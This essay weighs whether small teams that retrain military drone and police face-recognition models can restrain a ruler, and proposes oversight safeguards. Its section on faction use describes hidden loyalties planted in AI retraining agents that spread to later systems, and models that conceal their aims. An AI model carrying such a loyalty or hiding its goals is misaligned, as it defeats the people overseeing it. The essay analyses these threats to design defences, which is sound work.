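Beria had the problem McMahon and Slantchev describe, because the scientists knew far more than he did. When he was shown a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could be sure what it was. He was told that it was warm to the touch, and replied that somebody could have heated it. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion whether this one had looked the same. The scientists could perhaps have deceived him for a while, but a failed test would have exposed them. Engineers who retrain models run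 a similar risk if they deceive a ruler in wartime, because soldiers soon notice that a drone can't find tanks. The risk is lower in a quiet city.

The scientists did have some power, and they used it mostly to protect each other. When the physicist Lev Altshuler got into trouble for defending genetics, Khariton told Beria that the project needed him, and the authorities left him alone. Beria also protected Jewish scientists, which Holloway attributes to their usefulness. Physics survived while Trofim Lysenko destroyed Soviet genetics. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books credits the courage of several physicists for this, along with the lack of an ambitious charlatan among them.

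Some people refused to take part, and Holloway says they could do so if they kept quiet about it. Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic bomb project at least twice before he joined the work on the hydrogen bomb. The project went ahead without those who refused.

Piotr Kapitza went further and asked for a formal share of control. A celebrated physicist, he also ran the Soviet oxygen industry and had received the country's highest civilian title in April 1945. That autumn he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. He proposed that administrators' orders on the bomb should need a scientist's signature, and asked to leave the project if nothing changed. In 1946 the government removed him from all his posts, and he disappeared from public view for several years.

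Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suspects that Kapitza offered to resign in order to gain more influence. In his letters, Kapitza complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do things his way. People later remembered him as a man who had refused to build the bomb. Whatever his motive, he was one of the country's most honoured scientists, and he lost his job after asking for a veto. The bomb was ready less than four years after his letter.

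In March 1954, a year after Stalin's death, Kurchatov and several other scientists warned the Soviet leaders in a memo that a nuclear war could end all life on earth. Holloway thinks the leaders understood this, and Nikita Khrushchev privately called the weapons terrible. But Khrushchev had already reacted strongly to a briefing on nuclear weapons in 1953, so it is hard to say how much the memo added. The Soviet stockpile kept growing, to an estimated 40,000 weapons by the mid-1980s.

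Sakharov campaigned for a halt to nuclear tests and supported the treaty that moved them underground, while designing weapons himself, including the most powerful one ever exploded. In 1968 he published an essay abroad on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and the authorities removed him from secret work. His fame gave him some protection for another 12 years, until they exiled him to the city of Gorky for criticising the invasion of Afghanistan. None of this stopped the weapons programme, which had many other physicists by then.

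American scientists had more freedom but no more success in stopping a weapon. The government's main committee of scientific advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, and President Truman decided to build it anyway.

These physicists were probably harder to replace than any retraining team, since few people could do their work. They could protect colleagues and sometimes advise leaders, but they couldn't decide what happened to the weapons. Leaders could use a finished bomb without its designers' permission, and police can use an installed face matcher to find a protester without its engineers' permission. A drone system that needs new models every few weeks would give its engineers leverage that the physicists lacked, but they would be just as exposed to the police.

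### How a faction could use the team

A faction that wants to seize power could use a retraining team in three main ways. It could win over the team's members, copy their models, or have them build a hidden loyalty into the system.

A plotter can win over a small team with less risk of getting caught. Quinlivan points out that the more often plotters have to communicate, the more likely somebody is to uncover them. Suppose each engineer a plotter approaches has a 20% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is 7% if the plotter has to approach all 12 members of a team, and 51% if the team has three. Close surveillance would reduce both figures, and a ruler can watch three people very closely.

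Plotters would still need soldiers. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. An engineer could help hold off those forces by blinding the cameras for a few hours or grounding the drones. The team is therefore most useful to plotters who already have some troops.

Copying the models takes only one person with the right access, but it achieves less. A faction that stole a face matcher would have no cameras to connect it to and no state photo archive to search, and it could buy a decent one legally. A drone model might be harder to get without stealing it, but the stolen copy would start to become outdated within weeks. Copying therefore makes most sense for a faction that already controls part of the army or police and wants to keep that part running after a split.

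A hidden loyalty could be the most dangerous of the three, because it might last after the people who put it there had left. In a simple detector, it could only be a blind spot that favoured the faction. It could do more in the AI agents that carry out the retraining, where it could affect every later update. In the Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues describe how AI systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the systems they help to build. Researchers have already made experimental models that conceal their aims until they get a chance to act on them.

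The report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't control everything. A city with one face matcher, one supplier and three engineers lacks this protection.

### The same power can serve a lawful ruler's enemies

Engineers who can shut down police cameras to restrain a ruler could also use that power against a lawful government. People who hope that engineers will restrain a ruler usually imagine them refusing an unlawful order. If a president loses an election, refuses to leave and tells the police to use the cameras to find the opposition's organisers, engineers who shut the cameras down would be defending the constitution. But if the president won the election and the police need the cameras to find a group of officers planning a coup, the same shutdown would help the coup succeed.

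The engineers have the same skills and passwords in both cases. Anything that makes them better able to stop the president also makes them more valuable to the officers. After a disputed election, each side would claim to be the lawful one, and three engineers might have to choose between them in an afternoon with very little information.

A ruler can use this danger to argue for tighter personal control, and the argument is sometimes honest. But whether the team is loyal to a person or to an office matters as much as how loyal it is, because engineers who obey only the president are no protection against a president who breaks the law.

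The table gives rough judgements about when each outcome is most likely.

| What the team does | Conditions that make it more likely |
|---|---|
| Serves the ruler | The engineers are easy to replace but expect to keep their jobs, and they or their families would suffer if the ruler fell |
| Stands aside while the ruler falls | The opposition is moderate and would keep skilled staff on |
| Restrains the ruler | The models go stale faster than the ruler can find new engineers, and the team can refuse without risking prison |
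| Serves a faction | One or two people have access to everything, they expect to lose their jobs soon, and the plotters already have some troops |

In a city under an established ruler, the first outcome is by far the most likely. The ruler can watch so few engineers and pay them well, and if they refused to work, it would have little effect for years, though a faction might still find one of them useful for a night.

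An army at war is harder to judge, because its engineers have the most leverage when the enemy is advancing. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, generals stay loyal then because they would have to face the enemy themselves after a coup. Engineers who live within range of the enemy's drones have much the same reason to keep working, even for a ruler they want gone.

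## Rules that could make a small team a real check

In a country where courts and the legislature can still make the government obey, engineers can sometimes restrain a ruler without bringing a system down, by delaying an unlawful order for a few days and making sure that somebody outside the government finds out. They can do this even in a city, where a walkout would achieve little.

Five arrangements could give a small team this kind of power. The table gives rough judgements of each, for an overseer such as a legislative committee, court or independent inspector.

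| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Who could remove it | How the removal would show | Delay to an urgent update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bodies approve each release | One person puts a model or watchlist into use alone | Whoever appoints the heads of both bodies | Both approvals come from one person, or from two people with the same boss | Hours, if both bodies have someone on call |
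| Outsiders test each new model | The team misses a fault or hides one | The agency that gives the testers access | Models in use have no test result, or only one for an older version | Minutes for automatic tests, weeks for a full review |
| Records that the team can't alter | Somebody changes a model or watchlist and covers it up | Server administrators, or whoever controls the outside copies | Copies disagree, or new entries stop arriving | Seconds |
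| A legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, with protection | Engineers obey because refusing would ruin them | The legislature, or managers and prosecutors who punish people anyway | People who refused lose their jobs and the courts don't help them | None for most updates, about a day for a disputed one |
| Reports to a legislature or court on what the models look for | The system gets a new kind of target and nobody outside knows | The agency, by calling the reports secret, or the legislature's majority | Reports come late, get vaguer or omit targets that appear in the records | None, if the report can follow the release |

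The delays matter most to an army whose enemy adapts within days. If its models lost accuracy as fast as in the earlier drone illustration, a new model that would find 70% of targets if released immediately would find 68% if released after a two-day wait for approval, and 18% after a 90-day wait. No army at war would therefore follow a 90-day rule for every update.

### Separating corrections from new targets

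Most updates don't change what a system looks for. An army can retrain its tank model fifty times a year to keep up with new camouflage without adding any new kind of target. A sensible rule would approve these updates within hours and reserve the long review for new targets.

Washington State's law on police face recognition, in force since July 2021, makes a similar distinction. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020), a state or local agency must hold at least three community meetings before finalising a report on the software and its purpose, and must publish the report at least 90 days before using the software. If the agency later wants to use the software for a purpose not in the report, it must consult the public again. The law doesn't explicitly require this for a better version with the same purpose.

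The law also covers "enrolling" a person, which means adding their face to the gallery that the software searches. A rule that covered only new models would miss enrollment, which is the easiest way to use the cameras against protesters. The law also bars agencies from applying face recognition to people because of their political views or because they took part in a lawful event.

The law has no enforcement mechanism if an agency responds inadequately to public comments or independent tests, according to Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law*. It also exempts agencies that are under a federal order to use a particular face-recognition service, though they must still report that use.

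Sorting updates by purpose creates its own loophole. A drone team could put pictures of civilian minibuses under the existing label "military transport" without changing the list of targets. Only a test with pictures of civilian vehicles would reveal the change.

### Who gives the second approval

The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after software can do all the work. For military AI, it suggests that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. A three-person team is too small to divide control this way, so a second approval has to come from outside the team.

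Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with a few exceptions such as searches for missing people, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Even where an exception applies, a judge or an independent authority outside the police must approve each use. Two trained people must then separately confirm a match before the police act on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

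According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the police can start without approval in an emergency, but they have to request it within 24 hours and stop if the answer is no.

The EU rule covers the use of a system rather than its retraining, but an army could adapt the emergency procedure. The team would release a corrected model at once, the second body would review it within a day, and the team would restore the old version if the reviewers objected. This would be too risky for updates that add new kinds of target, because a drone can kill many people in a day.

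A ruler could also call every request an emergency. Washington's law has an exception for urgent cases as well, so the overseer should count how often officials use such exceptions. If officials label half of all requests urgent in a quiet month, the ordinary procedure has probably stopped working.

### The NGA's accreditation scheme

The closest real example of outside testing for military perception models is an accreditation scheme that the NGA, the US geospatial agency, began in 2024. The agency accredits models based on how their developers build and test them. By May 2025 it had accredited two, one used in its own Maven programme and one from another part of the intelligence community (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

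In spring 2026 the NGA opened the scheme to more companies, inviting them to put their vision models through a 90-day process. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help a firm win contracts, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. That round was due to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). There seems to be no public count of the models that passed.

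For a company's model, this is a test by an outsider. The test is less independent for the models in Maven, because the NGA runs both that programme and the accreditation scheme, as Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* reports. The agency has separate directors for AI programmes and AI standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data*. That is better than nothing, but both presumably answer to the same agency head, who could overrule the standards director to help the AI programmes.

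The scheme also mainly addresses mistakes. Whitworth linked it to avoiding catastrophic errors and to positive identification, which means being certain what a target is before attacking it. A model that found ambulances very reliably might do well on such a test, but nothing the NGA has published about the scheme suggests that accreditation involves asking whether anyone should be looking for ambulances. The agency's separate training course for developers and users does cover the law of armed conflict.

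Accreditation is also too slow. Whitworth promised to keep it swift, but he also described a tool that lets soldiers train a new model in the field within hours or days, and a 90-day process can't keep up with that. The NGA could accredit a unit's methods once and then run a fixed set of automatic tests on each new model, which would suit a scheme that already focuses on methods. The testers would have to keep the test images away from the unit.

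The agency is also under pressure to move faster. Its new Rapid Capabilities Office is supposed to cut the time for buying technology from years to weeks, and to take more risk, according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026). This doesn't abolish accreditation, but the NGA set up the scheme and could presumably weaken it without anyone else's approval. The agency also wants to supply vision models for autonomous military systems, where a bad model could do the most harm.

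Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the scheme still worked. In written testimony to Congress in March, the agency's deputy director said that Maven had over 30,000 active users and had cut the time needed to detect objects by up to 80% in some cases. But *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026) didn't mention accreditation or list the objects Maven's models look for. In July the NGA asked companies about future analytic tools, in an effort that builds on its accreditation work, but it posted the details only on a classified website (Camden, 2026, *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*). Members of Congress may hear more in secret sessions.

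### Records, refusals and reports

Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from all the model's values, and changing even one value almost certainly changes the code. If a court and a legislative committee each hold a list of approved fingerprints, an inspector can check within seconds whether the model in use matches one of them.

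A model's fingerprint can't show whether the model was bad to begin with. It also stays the same when somebody adds protesters to a watchlist, so the outside records have to include a fingerprint of the watchlist and the number of people on it. Washington's law requires agencies to keep records good enough for an audit, but it doesn't require anybody outside the agency to hold a copy. Automatic records take almost no time to keep, so an overseer should probably ask for them first.

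Protecting people who refuse could restore some of the check that is lost when automation shrinks a team. If protection raised each engineer's chance of speaking out from the 5% in the earlier example to 15%, a team of five would have a 56% chance of producing at least one whistleblower, compared with 46% for an unprotected team of 12. Nobody knows how much protection changes people's behaviour, so this example shows only that it could matter as much as team size.

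Forethought calls for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. These measures help people who report an order, but an engineer who refuses to carry it out also needs protection. Washington's face-recognition law contains a clear ban that the engineer could cite. It doesn't protect employees who refuse, although other state laws may.

The duty to refuse should be narrow so that it doesn't also help officers planning a coup. If the law lets engineers hold back only the disputed change, the existing models and watchlists keep running while a judge decides.

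AI agents could share this duty, since they do much of the work. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and to alert independent people if somebody asks for help with a coup. But a ruler who controls the agents may be able to replace them with more obedient ones.

Reports to a legislature are usually too slow to stop anything. In Washington, judges report each January on the face-surveillance warrants that expired the previous year, so the legislature could wait eleven months to learn about one that expired in February. In the EU, the police should notify two authorities of each live use, and these authorities report to the European Commission once a year, according to the Commission's *Recital 36*. For a drone system, a better report might be a single line sent to a committee on the day the army adds a new kind of target. Forethought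 wants information like this to reach several representatives from every major party, which makes it harder for the ruler's allies to suppress.

### Two requests, with the rules working

Suppose that two days after a march against the government, a city's interior minister asks the police to add the faces of 400 marchers to the watchlist. The law is like Washington's, and an independent commissioner has to approve additions.

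The commissioner refuses, because taking part in a lawful march isn't a reason to search for someone. If the police have evidence that ten of the marchers attacked people, they can submit those ten names. Outside testing wouldn't reveal the misuse, since the face matcher hasn't changed and would pass. If the minister tells a clerk to upload all 400 faces anyway, the clerk can lawfully refuse. If the clerk obeys, the court's copy of the records shows on Tuesday that the watchlist has grown by 400 without approval, and the legislature gets a report.

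Now suppose an army commander asks the drone team to add white minibuses as a target because rebels have started travelling in them. This is a new kind of target, so it gets the longer review. The outside testers try the new model on pictures of 1,000 minibuses, 20 of which carried rebels. It finds 900 of them, including 18 that carried rebels. The model therefore finds 90% of the minibuses, but 98% of those it finds carried only civilians.

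After seeing this result, the second body refuses to let drones attack minibuses based only on the model's identification. It might still allow the model to mark them on a map for people to investigate. If the commander then asks the team to relabel minibuses as military transport, the testers can detect the change using their pictures of civilian vehicles. The engineers can also refuse, and the fingerprints show whether anyone installs the relabeled model anyway.

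### The same requests with one person in charge

In the second version, a security chief holds both approvals, appoints the testers, controls the records, handles complaints from staff and writes the reports to the legislature.

A clerk uploads the 400 faces in a few minutes. The minibus model takes a couple of days, mostly for labelling and training. The testers find the same 98%, but their report goes to the chief, who files it. An engineer who objects has to complain to the person who gave the order. The legislature reads that the army has "improved vehicle detection".

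All five arrangements still exist on paper, and each has produced a signed document, so an overseer who counted safeguards would find none missing. The overseer would learn more by asking who appointed each signer, who can dismiss them, and when one of them last said no.

### When the ruler ignores the law

One objection is that these rules fail when people need them most. A commissioner's signature won't stop a ruler willing to jail protesters for marching. Forethought accepts part of this objection, conceding that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power.

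Ignoring the rules takes more people and attracts more attention. With all five arrangements working, at least six people must go along with the minibus order: two approvers, a tester, an engineer, an outside record-keeper and the author of the report. If each has an independent 20% chance of refusing or speaking out, the order goes through quietly 26% of the time. When the security chief holds every approval, only the chief and an engineer have to go along, and the figure rises to 64%. A ruler who picks all six for loyalty can remove most of that difference, but would have to replace several officials first, and people may notice.

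Forethought adds that some leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could deter them even if nobody ever tests those safeguards. It also argues that leaders find it harder to remove rules that impose little burden. This is another reason to approve routine corrections quickly, because a rule that leaves drones unable to see properly for weeks gives a ruler a valid excuse to abolish it.

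The reply is convincing for a democracy whose leader is dismantling checks one at a time, because courts, legislators and voters can still react. It is much weaker for a coup that is over in days, and it hardly applies to an established dictatorship, where the ruler already appoints everyone on the list. In a dictatorship, the rules could even make an abuse look lawful.

An early warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. A legislature could decide in advance that funding for the cameras stops whenever the outside copies of the records stop, so its members wouldn't have to agree on a response during a crisis.
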